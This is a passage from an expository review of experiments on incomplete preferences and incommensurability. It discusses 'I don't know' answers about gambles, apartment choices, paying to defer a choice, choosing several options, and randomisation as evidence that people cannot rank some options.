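When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent said they ranked the two exactly the same, and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. So nearly everyone understood when to answer "exactly the same". This checks attention more than it checks how people handle hard comparisons, since they can see that (9, 11) is as good as (9, 11) without weighing anything.

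Better evidence comes from which comparisons drew each answer. Nielsen and Rigotti plotted each gamble as a point, with one payout on each axis, and measured the distance between the gambles in each comparison. In comparisons with (9, 11), the average distance was 4.7 when people said "exactly the same" and 6.3 when they said "I don't know". In comparisons with (14, 2), the averages were 6.0 and 9.2. Chance is very unlikely to produce either difference. People tended to call gambles the same when the payouts were fairly similar, and to say they didn't know when one gamble paid much more if the word was a verb and much less if it wasn't.

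A range of acceptable odds would produce this pattern. Suppose a participant finds every chance of a verb from 0.3 to 0.4 equally reasonable, and again cares only about average payouts:

| Gamble | Distance from (9, 11) | Worth at 0.3 | Worth at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 11) | 0 | $9.60 | $9.80 |
| (8, 13) | 2.2 | $9.50 | $10.00 |
| (5, 19) | 8.9 | $9.20 | $10.60 |

Neither (8, 13) nor (5, 19) has a higher expected payout than (9, 11) at every chance between 0.3 and 0.4. Adding 11 cents to both payouts of (8, 13) would put it ahead throughout that range, but (5, 19) would need more than 40 cents. The further apart two such gambles are, the more must be added to one to put it ahead throughout. The calculation is the same for a participant who thinks one chance in the range is correct but can't tell which. The distances are therefore good evidence against indifference, but they don't help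 distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty.

Response times add little evidence. Participants took 8.8 seconds on average to state a preference, 9.7 seconds to say "exactly the same" and 10.5 seconds to say "I don't know". The difference between stating a preference and saying "I don't know" was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.076). When participants had to choose, they took only about a tenth of a second longer on comparisons where they had said "I don't know" than on the others, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.867).

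Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether "I don't know" answers were consistent with participants' other answers. If someone cannot rank a gamble against the reference gamble, she should not prefer the reference gamble to one that pays more than the first in both cases. When participants stated a preference about such a better-paying gamble, they preferred it to the reference gamble 87 per cent of the time. When they stated a preference about a gamble that paid less than the one they could not rank, they preferred the reference gamble 78 per cent of the time. "I don't know" answers therefore mostly fell, as they should, between the gambles a person liked better than the reference gamble and those she liked less. The figures for "exactly the same" answers were almost identical, at 89 and 79 per cent.

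Nielsen and Rigotti could have run a small-improvement test on the same data, because the list included both (7, 16) and (8, 17), which pays a dollar more in each case. But they do not report how many people said "I don't know" about both gambles, and the percentages above count only stated preferences, so they leave these people out.

### What changes when people have to choose

The second set of comparisons allowed only two answers, so it shows what an ordinary survey would have recorded. In 14 per cent of the cases where participants stated a preference with four answers available, they chose the other gamble when they had only two. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many of these reversals come from incomplete preferences that people are not aware of. Since 95 per cent of participants reversed themselves at least once, Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that up to 98 per cent have some incomplete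 preferences, stated or hidden.

The 98 per cent is less striking than it looks, because a participant who made a mistake in only one comparison in 20 would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. Participants certainly made some mistakes, because they failed to rank a gamble higher in 11 per cent of the cases where it paid more whatever the word was.

A more persuasive finding is that reversals and "I don't know" answers clustered on the same questions. The share of people who said they didn't know and the share who reversed a stated preference had a correlation of 0.83 across the comparisons with (9, 11), and 0.80 across those with (14, 2). Some questions are evidently harder than others, and more people answer "I don't know" to the hard ones. People who reversed themselves may still have had a ranking, because people with definite preferences also make more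 mistakes when those preferences are slight.

Forced choices were also less consistent with one another. Each participant compared every gamble on the list with both (9, 11) and (14, 2), and compared those two with each other, so Nielsen and Rigotti could look for cycles, the familiar violation of transitivity. Cycles appeared in 4.0 per cent of forced choices, against 1.7 per cent of the preferences that people stated when they had four possible answers. Counting violations that involve an "exactly the same" answer raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent, which still leaves a small gap (p = 0.018).

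Nielsen and Rigotti write that indifference and incompleteness can explain about a third of the violations under forced choice. Their evidence is that 29 per cent of these violations involved a comparison that the participant had elsewhere called "exactly the same" or said she didn't know how to rank. But so did 22 per cent of the cases without a violation. The difference is statistically significant but only seven percentage points, and most violations arose in comparisons where people had been willing to state a preference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that for questions as simple as these, forced choice probably gives a fairly good picture of people's tastes.

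### Unsure of the odds, or of their own tastes?

A person may be unable to rank two gambles because she doesn't know the odds or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to take. The economist Truman Bewley models the first case by giving her a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Robert Aumann models the second by keeping the odds fixed and giving her a set of utility functions, which describe how much each sum of money is worth to her. In both models, she prefers a gamble only if it is better under every member of the set, as with the range of weights in the example of law and music.

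Nielsen and Rigotti chose the Word of the Day because participants could have either kind of difficulty with it. After the comparisons, they asked participants how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their estimate. Forty-seven per cent were not certain. Of these, 43 per cent had said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Those who were not certain also gave a range for the probability, 19 percentage points wide on average, and people with wider ranges were no more likely to have said "I don't know".

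They then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people, this time with known odds. The word "verb" appeared on one card in three for half of the participants, and on one card in two for the rest. The experimenters streamed the draw live so that participants could check it, but nobody watched. Although only 11 per cent of these people were unsure of the odds, 37 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, nearly the same as the 39 per cent in the original experiment.

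Unknown odds may still have contributed a little. Among people who put the chance of a verb near one half, those who were unsure of that chance said they could not compare in 3.0 per cent of comparisons, and those who were certain of it because they had seen the cards said so in 2.0 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Among people whose estimate was near one third, there was no real difference.

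So ignorance of the odds is not the main reason people said they didn't know. Suppose a participant knows that one card in three is a verb and has to compare (14, 2) with (9, 9). The first gamble pays $10 on average and the second pays $9 for certain. She has to decide how much safety is worth to her, and learning more about the cards could not help her do that, just as learning more about the war could not have settled the choice for Sartre's student.

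Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the source is "imprecise tastes", but that term covers two conditions. A respondent may have no settled attitude to risk, so that several rankings are equally right for her, or she may have one that she has not yet discovered. At one point they call the source "preference uncertainty", which describes only the second condition. A respondent who knows the odds may also be uncertain about facts. If she hasn't worked out that (14, 2) pays $10 on average, she doesn't know something that might settle the comparison for her.

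### What the fourth answer cannot separate

Taken literally, "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2" implies that there is a ranking to know, so it is the right answer for a participant who has a preference but hasn't discovered it. Another participant may have thought about it and concluded that she ranks neither gamble above the other and doesn't rank them equally. She will probably give the same answer, even though she isn't unsure about her preference, because the other three answers are false for her.

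The reasons people gave afterwards suggest uncertainty more than incommensurability. Given a list of possible reasons for saying "I don't know", 75 per cent of those who had used the answer ticked that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and 17 per cent ticked that they did not know how to compare the gambles. The second reason is closer to incommensurability, though neither describes it exactly. People could tick more than one reason, and 84 per cent ticked at least one of these two, so only about 9 per cent reported trouble comparing without also reporting that they didn't know their preference.

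One of Nielsen and Rigotti's own checks shows the difficulty. To show that people would use the fourth answer when they should, they recruited 200 more participants and hid some of the payouts behind symbols, written here as x and y. Each symbol stood for a sum between $0 and $20. Participants knew that the same symbol always stood for the same sum and different symbols for different sums.

| Comparison | Preferred one | "Exactly the same" | "I don't know" |
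|---|---|---|---|
| (14, x) and (14, x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (8, x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14, x) and (14, y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair with complicated sums | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with complicated sums | 39% | 11% | 51% |

The first two rows show that hidden information did not by itself make people say "I don't know", since they ranked the gambles when the missing sum made no difference to the ranking. In the last two rows, participants had to work out payouts from formulas such as 5 − 3x + y − 2, and about half gave up.

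The comparison of (14, x) with (14, y) is the most useful for telling uncertainty from incommensurability. Both gambles pay $14 if the word is not a verb. If it is a verb, one pays more, because x and y are different sums. Only money is at stake, so there is nothing to trade off and one gamble is definitely better. Participants could not tell which, and 36 per cent said they didn't know how they ranked the two. That answer was sensible, as was "exactly the same", since neither gamble looked more promising, but it was not a report of incommensurability.

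In this version, 76 per cent of people said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take the increase as evidence that participants trusted the payment rule and understood the answer. The increase does support that, but it is equally good evidence that people use the answer to report ordinary ignorance. This hardly matters for their purpose, because they want to know which answers people would rather an analyst did not use to infer their preferences. Someone who is guessing has as much reason to withhold her answer as someone who finds the options incommensurable. An economist can also say that both people have incomplete preferences, because someone who has no idea how likely x is to exceed y has no ranking of the two gambles as they stand.

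The difference matters to anyone deciding what to do next. Telling a participant what x and y are would end her hesitation at once, whereas Raz's lawyer-clarinettist might learn everything about both careers and still be unable to rank them. Nielsen and Rigotti's fourth answer separates people who have not ranked two options from people who rank them equally, but it cannot show whether the first group could rank them if they knew more.

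### Rent against distance

Walasek and Brown exclude gambles from their review of incommensurability in psychology because they consider gambles unlike the choices people make in daily life. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles are also unlikely to reveal incommensurability, since every payout is in dollars. Choices between apartments are a better test, because a lower rent and a shorter journey are good in different ways.

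*Analyse expérimentale du comportement décisionnel* (Deparis, Mousseau and Oztürk, 2010) describes an experiment in which third-year students at an engineering school near Paris compared apartments that differed in rent and in closeness to the places that mattered to them. The students were actually looking for somewhere to live during an internship. In the first stage, a student could pick either apartment or say that she was indifferent. The experimenters adjusted the apartments in response to her answers to find sets that she treated as equally good. In the second stage, half of the students could also call two apartments incomparable, meaning that they could not choose between the two but did not consider them equivalent.

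This design can vary the conflict between two apartments that are equally good according to the student's earlier answers. Suppose she has treated three apartments as equally good: one at €600 and 20 minutes away, one at €650 and 15 minutes away, and one at €900 and next door. The first and second differ a little in price and distance, and the first and third differ a lot. If she is truly indifferent among all three, the size of the differences shouldn't affect her answer. Deparis and his co-authors predicted that it would. They expected that as the conflict grew, students would call apartments incomparable more often, and would take longer to decide when that answer wasn't available.

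*When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences* (Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that varied conflict in this way. People who could answer "incomparable" did so more often when each option had a large advantage over the other. When that answer was unavailable, large advantages made people say more often that they were indifferent.

The second half of this result is more worrying for survey designers, because it suggests that when the only way to avoid choosing is to answer "indifferent", people who would otherwise call two options incomparable give that answer. The designer then records exact ties where they are least plausible. The evidence comes from comparing people who could say the options were incomparable with people who couldn't, so it doesn't show what any individual would have done. But there is no obvious reason why a large conflict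 would make anyone more indifferent. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants kept "exactly the same" and "I don't know" fairly separate, but they were offered both answers.

The apartment research separates incommensurability from uncertainty no better than the research on gambles does. Deparis and colleagues define incomplete preferences as refusing to compare two options or being unable to compare them "with confidence", which covers both. The 2010 paper also lists uncertainty about the options and lack of experience among the reasons someone might call them incomparable. For example, a student who has never lived 40 minutes from work may not know how much she would mind the commute.

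### Choosing without a common scale

Walasek and Brown offer an explanation of what people do when they have to choose anyway. They borrow from Chang the idea of a "covering value", the respect in which someone compares two things. When two covering values matter and have no common scale, they think a person can either decide on one of them alone or count how many of them favor each option. They illustrate the second method with three apartments, whose order depends on the respect in which someone compares them:

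| Respect | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who chooses by counting wins will therefore prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters. On this account, cycles in forced choices need not be mistakes. Reversals need not be mistakes either, because a person may decide on rent one day and on location the next. Walasek and Brown expect that many such inconsistencies would disappear if experimenters told people which value to judge by, such as battery life when choosing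 a phone, but they offer this as a thought experiment.

They also argue that where values have no common scale, people gain nothing by registering more than how the options rank on each value. That is hard to reconcile with the apartment results. An apartment ranks first on rent whether it is €50 or €500 cheaper, so a person who registered only the ranking would treat a small conflict and a large one alike, but Deparis and colleagues found that people did not. A range of acceptable weights explains the finding more easily, since bigger advantages on each side make the totals depend more on the weight, as they did for the gambles.

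Allowing a range of weights also deals with an objection that Walasek and Brown discuss. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant patient with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. She would accept it without hesitation, which Baron takes to show that people can weigh the two considerations against each other. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule, such as dealing with the most serious threat first, would lead to the same choice. Her choice would be equally easy if many weights were acceptable and the treatment came out ahead on all of them, as the legal career did once its income score reached 12.

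### Why the rates differ so much

Earlier experiments with gambles produced very different figures. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, about 10 per cent of people were undecided in the first experiments to offer both an indifference answer and "I do not know", by Cohen, Jaffray and Said in 1985 and 1987. In a 2015 experiment by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 87 per cent said at least once that they were not sure of their preference.

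Both teams used price lists, which set one option, such as a gamble, against a series of rising sums of money, one to a row. A participant usually prefers the gamble in the first rows and the money in the later ones, and the row where she switches shows roughly what the gamble is worth to her. Price lists are good at exposing hesitation because every list includes the rows where the participant finds it hardest to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti gave everybody the same pairs, and many were easy for most people. But the use of price lists can't explain why one of the two teams that used them found 10 per cent and the other 87.

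| Experiment | What happened after the answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The experimenter chose for the participant | About 10% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | The question did not count towards payment | 39% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Nothing, as the participant also had to name a switching point | 87% |

A likelier explanation is that the experiments differed in what participants lost by admitting doubt. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a participant who said she didn't know gave up control of the outcome, so anyone with even a slight leaning had a reason to state it. In that of Cubitt and colleagues, she could mark several rows as "not sure" and still name the point at which she would switch, so she lost nothing by admitting doubt, even if she leaned clearly one way. The 87 per cent therefore lacked full confidence in at least one choice, which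 is a much weaker condition than having no ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti's rule, which neither took away control nor asked for a choice as well, gave a figure in between. The three studies also differed in their wording and gambles, so they can't prove this explanation, but the order of their results is consistent with it.

The figures count everyone who gave the answer even once, so they also depend on how many questions the survey asks. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, "I don't know" made up about 2.7 per cent of answers. If everyone had been equally likely to give it in each of the 48 comparisons between different gambles, about 73 per cent of people would have used it at least once, compared with about 24 per cent in a survey of ten questions. The actual figure was only 39 per cent because some people used the answer repeatedly and most never did.

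The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payouts but kept the same four answers and the same kind of payment, the share of people who said "I don't know" at least once rose from 39 to 76 per cent. The rate from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how often people will decline to compare other things, such as jobs or medical treatments.

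## Can incommensurability be read from choices alone?

Many economists would rather infer preferences from choices than ask people whether they can compare two options, because how often people say they can't depends on the wording of the question and on what they lose by saying so. But economists can learn very little from a single forced choice. If a woman has to pick law or music and picks law, she may prefer law. She may also be indifferent and have picked whichever came first, or she may find the careers incommensurable and have picked one only because she had to. Paying her according to her answer doesn't separate these cases, because it gives her a reason to pick law if she prefers it, but she may still pick law if she has no preference.

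Asking more questions of the same kind is of limited help. If a respondent picks law on Monday and music on Tuesday, she probably has no strong preference, but she could be indifferent, undecided or careless. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) discusses someone who picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and who picks x when all three are on offer. She may be forcing herself to choose between things she cannot rank, but there are also 11 ways to explain her choices under a model of limited attention, in which she has a complete ranking but doesn't always notice every option. There are 12 more in which she discards some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. Models of these two kinds account for nearly all the inconsistent choices in the experimental data examined in the paper.

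Experimenters looking for incommensurability have therefore let participants do more than pick one option. Some let them choose several options at once, some let them pay a small amount to postpone the choice, and some let them leave it to chance.

### Comparing choices from different menus

Economists have commonly believed that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute this. They argue that if a person is indifferent between A and B, the two are interchangeable, so whenever both are on offer and she is willing to choose one, she should be willing to choose the other. If A and B are incommensurable, she may be willing to choose B but not A, because something else on offer beats A without beating B.

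Take three options: the legal career (A), the same career with a higher salary (A+) and the musical career (B). Suppose we could see every option a person would be willing to choose from each menu (a set of available options). The table shows what she would choose if she were indifferent between A and B, and what she might choose if B were incommensurable with both A and A+.

| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | B incommensurable with A and A+; she accepts any option that nothing beats | B incommensurable with A and A+; she chooses only an option at least as good as all the others |
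|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | Puts off the choice |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B | Puts off the choice |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B | Puts off the choice |

The menu of A and B does not distinguish the indifferent person from the one in the middle column, since both would accept either career. Adding A+ to the menu distinguishes them, because the indifferent person then accepts only A+, while the other still accepts B but no longer accepts A. This is the small-improvement argument applied to choices instead of judgements. Her choices violate a standard rule of choice theory, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out accepting both A and B from one menu but B and not A from another menu that contains both. Eliaz and Ok built their theory on a weaker rule that permits this.

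The method requires more data than most experiments record. If the person in the middle column has to name a single option, she may name A+ from both of the last two menus, making her choices the same as the indifferent person's.

The test is also better at detecting incommensurability than at detecting indifference. Someone who always accepts or rejects two options together may be indifferent between them, or she may find them incommensurable when nothing else on offer beats one without beating the other. Eliaz and Ok rule out the second case with a condition they call regularity: if two options are incommensurable, there must be a third that she can rank against one of them but not the other, like A+ in the example. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this condition places no further restriction on choices. Choices could therefore never show it to be false,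 so an experimenter who relies on it has to assume it.

### Paying to put off the choice

The right-hand column of the table describes a person who declines to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Someone indifferent between them would have had no reason to leave without one.

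Danan and Ziegelmeyer ran an early experiment on this idea in 2006. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, participants considered a lottery and a sum of money. They could commit at once to a slightly improved version of either, or keep both original options and choose between them a week later. Suppose the sum was €10 and the improvement 20 cents. Someone who prefers the money should take €10.20 now. Someone who is indifferent should take either improved option, because each is better than both originals. Waiting makes sense for someone who cannot rank the two, even after one is improved.

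Some participants did wait, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that they were indecisive. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish to keep one's options open. A person who will find out during the week whether she needs cash has a good reason to wait, even if she can rank the two options today. Halevy and colleagues similarly object that participants in deferral experiments generally choose at two different times, so they may defer because they expect to learn something or change their minds.

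Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested deferral with ordinary goods. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but different advantages (the one with the least familiar brand, for example, was the only wireless model). One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Each participant then made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four received the headset. Those who had deferred paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and those who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6. A participant who preferred one headset, or was indifferent among the best, could avoid these costs by choosing straight away.

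Of those allowed to defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and these participants deferred at nearly half of the menus on average. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have been paying for information. In the second, they received no new information but deferred about as often. The lower price of deferring may partly explain this, but information cannot have been the only motive.

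People also deferred when there was nothing to compare. The first experiment included menus with only one headset. Of the 144 participants who were allowed to defer and had passed the other checks, 58 deferred on at least one of these menus, risking £1 to postpone a decision with only one possible outcome. Costa-Gomes and colleagues reasonably excluded these 58 from the analysis, but there were enough of them to suggest that many people defer because they dislike what is on offer or have misunderstood the task.

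More persuasive evidence comes from the choices that people did make. If people choose arbitrarily when forced to choose between incommensurable options, letting them decline should make their remaining choices more consistent. Across both experiments, 71 per cent of those who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who could not (p = 0.018). But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the menus where each participant had actually chosen. About 10 per cent of the simulated people in the deferral group were consistent by luck, and almost none in the other group. Subtracting these shares reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about four.

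The result was clearer when people were grouped by their answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among people forced to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, against 70 per cent of the most decisive third. Among those who could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Forcing a choice seems to have made indecisive people less consistent without affecting decisive people, as one would expect if indecisive people had more pairs they could not rank. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

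### Choosing several options, or none

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combines deferral with a record of every option a person would accept, which Eliaz and Ok's theory needs. Participants made 50 decisions, each from a menu of two, three or four bundles, and could choose as many bundles as they liked. Each bundle was a pair of £10 gift cards, such as one for a supermarket and one for a bookshop. In one treatment, 138 people had to choose at least one bundle from every menu. In the other, 135 people could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

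Each participant started with £2.40 and at the end received a bundle from one of the menus. If she had chosen some but not all of the bundles on that menu, she now picked one, and kept the full £2.40 if it was among those she had chosen or £1.20 if it was not. If she had chosen every bundle, she received one at random and kept the £2.40. If she had deferred, she picked a bundle now and kept £2.10. Someone who was indifferent among all the bundles could therefore choose them all at no cost and had no reason to pay 30p to defer. Someone with a favorite had a reason to name it, because she might receive a different bundle if she chose them all.

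Gerasimou compared each person's decisions with three models, which correspond to the three columns of the earlier table. Under utility maximisation, the person has a complete ranking, possibly with ties. Under "undominated choice", her preferences are incomplete and she will choose any option that no other option beats. Under "dominant choice", her preferences are also incomplete, but she chooses an option only if it is at least as good as every other, and defers if there is none. Dominant choice separates indifference from incommensurability most sharply, because a person offered two bundles chooses both if she is indifferent and neither if she cannot rank them.

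For each model, a computer searched every possible ranking of the six bundles for the one that best fitted a participant's decisions. The participant's score was the number of the 50 decisions that would have to change for a perfect fit, with a partly correct decision counting as a fraction of a mistake. Gerasimou counts a model as explaining a person well if the score is five or less. Among 10,000 simulated people choosing at random in each treatment, nobody scored below about 14.

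| Best-fitting model | Had to choose | Could defer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 | 30 | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 | 7 | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 | 37 (14%) |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 | 122 (45%) |

One of the models explained the choices of about 55 per cent of people well. Utility maximisation did so for 33 per cent, and one of the two models of incomplete preferences for 22 per cent. The results differed greatly between the treatments. Among people who had to choose, utility maximisation fitted best for 44 per cent and a model of incomplete preferences for 12 per cent. Among those who could defer, the figures were 22 and 33 per cent. The two groups took part on different dates, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. Forced choice probably makes some people who cannot rank all their options look as if they can.

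Of the 37 people whose choices fitted the dominant choice model, 30 appeared to be indifferent between some bundles and unable to rank others. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical record of the two states occurring together.

People deferred on 12 per cent of the menus with two bundles but only 4 per cent of those with four. Dominant choice can explain why they deferred less often when they had more options. Suppose a person has one clear favorite among the six bundles and cannot rank the other five. She defers only when her favorite is missing, which happens on ten of the 15 menus of two and five of the 15 menus of four.

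The classification of individuals is less reliable than the overall pattern. When Gerasimou fitted the models to each half of the decisions separately, only 15 of the 74 people in the deferral treatment whose choices the models explained well had the same best model in both halves and overall. Some of this instability is to be expected with only 25 decisions. But for 17 people the best model changed from one of incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, and Gerasimou suggests that they may have learned their preferences during the experiment. If so, they were at first uncertain how they ranked the options.

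Choosing everything is not a reliable sign of indifference either. People who could not defer chose every bundle on the menu in about 8.5 per cent of their decisions, compared with 6.9 per cent for people who could. The difference is small but statistically significant. Deparis and colleagues found a similar result when people could not call two apartments incomparable.

Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that removes one reason to defer a choice between two lotteries. A participant may still defer, but if that choice counts, she must then accept a mixture that gives each lottery some chance. Since she can't defer and later take exactly the lottery she wants, she should state any definite preference at once.

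### Leaving the choice to chance

Accepting a coin toss in a questionnaire is weak evidence of indifference or of anything else, but experimenters can learn more by observing how often people randomise when money is at stake. Cettolin and Riedl showed participants two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. A participant won €15 if the ball drawn from her urn was the color she had chosen. Urn B had the same unknown mix of colors throughout, while Urn A's known mix varied over 21 rows, from 100 red balls to none in steps of five. In each row, she could choose either urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for her.

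Someone who puts the chance of winning from Urn B at 45 per cent should choose Urn A whenever it offers more than that and Urn B whenever A offers less, so she is indifferent in at most one row. If instead she finds every chance from 35 to 55 per cent reasonable and cannot settle on one, she cannot rank the urns when A offers 40, 45 or 50 per cent, and she may leave all three choices to the random device. About half of the participants used the device more than once.

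Cettolin and Riedl checked whether these people were careless or ignored small differences by replacing the unknown urn with a sure payment. In that version, hardly anyone used the random device more than once. Cettolin and Riedl also note that their method will miss some incomplete preferences, because a person who cannot rank the urns may still pick one.

Agranov and Ortoleva found much more randomisation, even without unknown odds (summarised in Adeney 2026, *Motivating Mixtures*). In one experiment, 71 per cent of participants changed their answer to a question about lotteries even when the repetitions came one after another. In another, participants went down lists of choices between two lotteries and could mix the two in any row. Over 75 per cent mixed in at least two thirds of the questions. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, participants often mixed over a wide range even when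 one option was a sure sum of money, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Cettolin and Riedl's version with a sure payment. How the mixture is offered may matter. Cettolin and Riedl's participants had to say that they were indifferent, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva's could set the chances themselves, in steps of 10 per cent.

Agranov and Ortoleva point out that incomplete preferences, which leave a person with no ranking to act on, are only one possible reason for this mixing. An indifferent person loses nothing by mixing. Another person may mix as a hedge. If she is offered a bet on red and a bet on black from an urn with unknown proportions of each, tossing a coin between the bets gives her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and she may prefer that protection to either bet. A third person has a ranking but applies it with some noise, so she judges one lottery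 better on most occasions and the other better on the rest.

Some people seem to mix for none of these reasons. Adeney describes an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which participants could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70 per cent of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum. Nobody finds two sums of money incommensurable, so these people either enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood the task. Mixing is therefore weak evidence of incomplete preferences when it is free and easy to choose.

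Charging people to mix can help to separate hedging from having no ranking. Someone who mixes as a hedge prefers the mixture to either option, so she should be willing to pay something for it. Cettolin and Riedl later tested this with people who had mixed more than once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about a third were always willing to pay a small amount to mix, and half never were. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that the half who never paid had incomplete preferences. This conclusion depends on the price being small enough, because someone who values hedging at less than the experimenter charges would also refuse to pay.

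### Ruling out complete preferences

Halevy and colleagues use very weak assumptions to work out which choices people with complete preferences could make. They then look for choices outside that range, rather than relying on any one sign of indecision.

Their 218 participants, students at the University of Toronto, judged which of two shapes had the larger area, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Each of the 12 rounds had three questions. One compared a bet on the left-hand shape with a lottery that offered the same prize with a known chance of winning. The participant gave a lower and an upper limit for that chance, which could be equal, and the computer then drew the chance at random. She received the bet if the chance was below her lower limit and the lottery if it was above her upper limit. If it was between the two, a coin toss decided. Another question did the same for the right-hand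 shape. The last asked her to bet on one of the shapes or divide her chances between them.

Suppose that a participant gives limits of 45 and 55 per cent for both shapes and divides her chances evenly in the last question. Halevy and colleagues use this case to show how the method excludes one explanation after another:

1. She does not have a single estimate of the chances. If she thought each shape equally likely to be larger, she would take any lottery above 50 per cent and refuse any below it, so all her limits would be 50.
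2. She is not simply being cautious. Someone who judges each bet by the lowest chance she considers possible might give 45 for both shapes, but she would still give single numbers.
3. She is not hedging either. By setting her upper limits at 55, she has chosen a coin toss between the left-hand bet and a 55 per cent lottery over that lottery itself, and has done the same with the right-hand bet. If her preferences are complete, she must find each toss at least as good as the lottery. If she also likes hedging, an even mixture of the two tosses must be at least as good too.
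4. That mixture gives her the left-hand bet a quarter of the time, the right-hand bet a quarter of the time and the lottery half of the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her total chance is 25 per cent from the bets and 27.5 per cent from the lottery, or 52.5 per cent. She would have to find this at least as good as a 55 per cent chance of the same prize.

The contradiction disappears if her preferences are incomplete. Choosing the toss then shows only that she did not prefer the lottery, not that she found the toss at least as good. Suppose she thinks the left-hand shape's chance of being larger could be anything from 45 to 55 per cent. The right-hand shape's chance then has the same range, so she cannot rank either bet against a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of winning.

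The argument in steps 3 and 4 applies to a very broad class of preferences. It assumes completeness, no dislike of hedging, a wish to win and a weak form of transitivity. Most of economists' standard models for unknown odds belong to a narrower class, in which the two upper limits cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. When participants gave a range for at least one shape, their upper limits added up to 126 per cent on average.

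In 53 per cent of all rounds, people behaved as if they had a single estimate of the chances. In 41 per cent, they gave at least one range. Of the rounds with a range, 90 per cent were inconsistent with the narrower class of complete preferences and 43 per cent with the broader one.

People mixed in the last question in 63 per cent of rounds, and Halevy and colleagues also sorted these rounds by what could explain the mixing. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of them and hedging another 38 per cent. Neither could explain the remaining 30 per cent, which they attribute to incomplete preferences. They regard this share as a lower bound, because someone with no ranking may still have made a choice that hedging could explain.

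Mistakes could bias the figure in the other direction. Participants broke the rule about upper limits that produced the contradiction above in only 18 per cent of the rounds with a range. Most rejections of the broad class came from a mismatch between questions, such as a person setting a lower limit of 60 per cent for the right-hand shape and then giving it only 70 per cent of her chances in the last question. Carelessness could explain such a mismatch, but 63 per cent of the people who did well on a quiz about the rules still broke the restrictions at least once, compared with 73 per cent of all participants. People also spent slightly longer on the rounds in which they broke the restrictions.

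The method also depends on participants considering each possible lottery separately. Someone who thought about the random draw as a whole would never give a range. If she replaced limits of 45 and 55 with a single 50, she would still receive the bet half of the time when the draw fell between 45 and 55, but would receive the lottery only when its chance of winning was above 50%. This would raise her average chance of winning in that range by 1.25 percentage points. Participants who saw this would give single numbers even if they could not rank the bets, so Halevy and colleagues would undercount people who cannot rank them.

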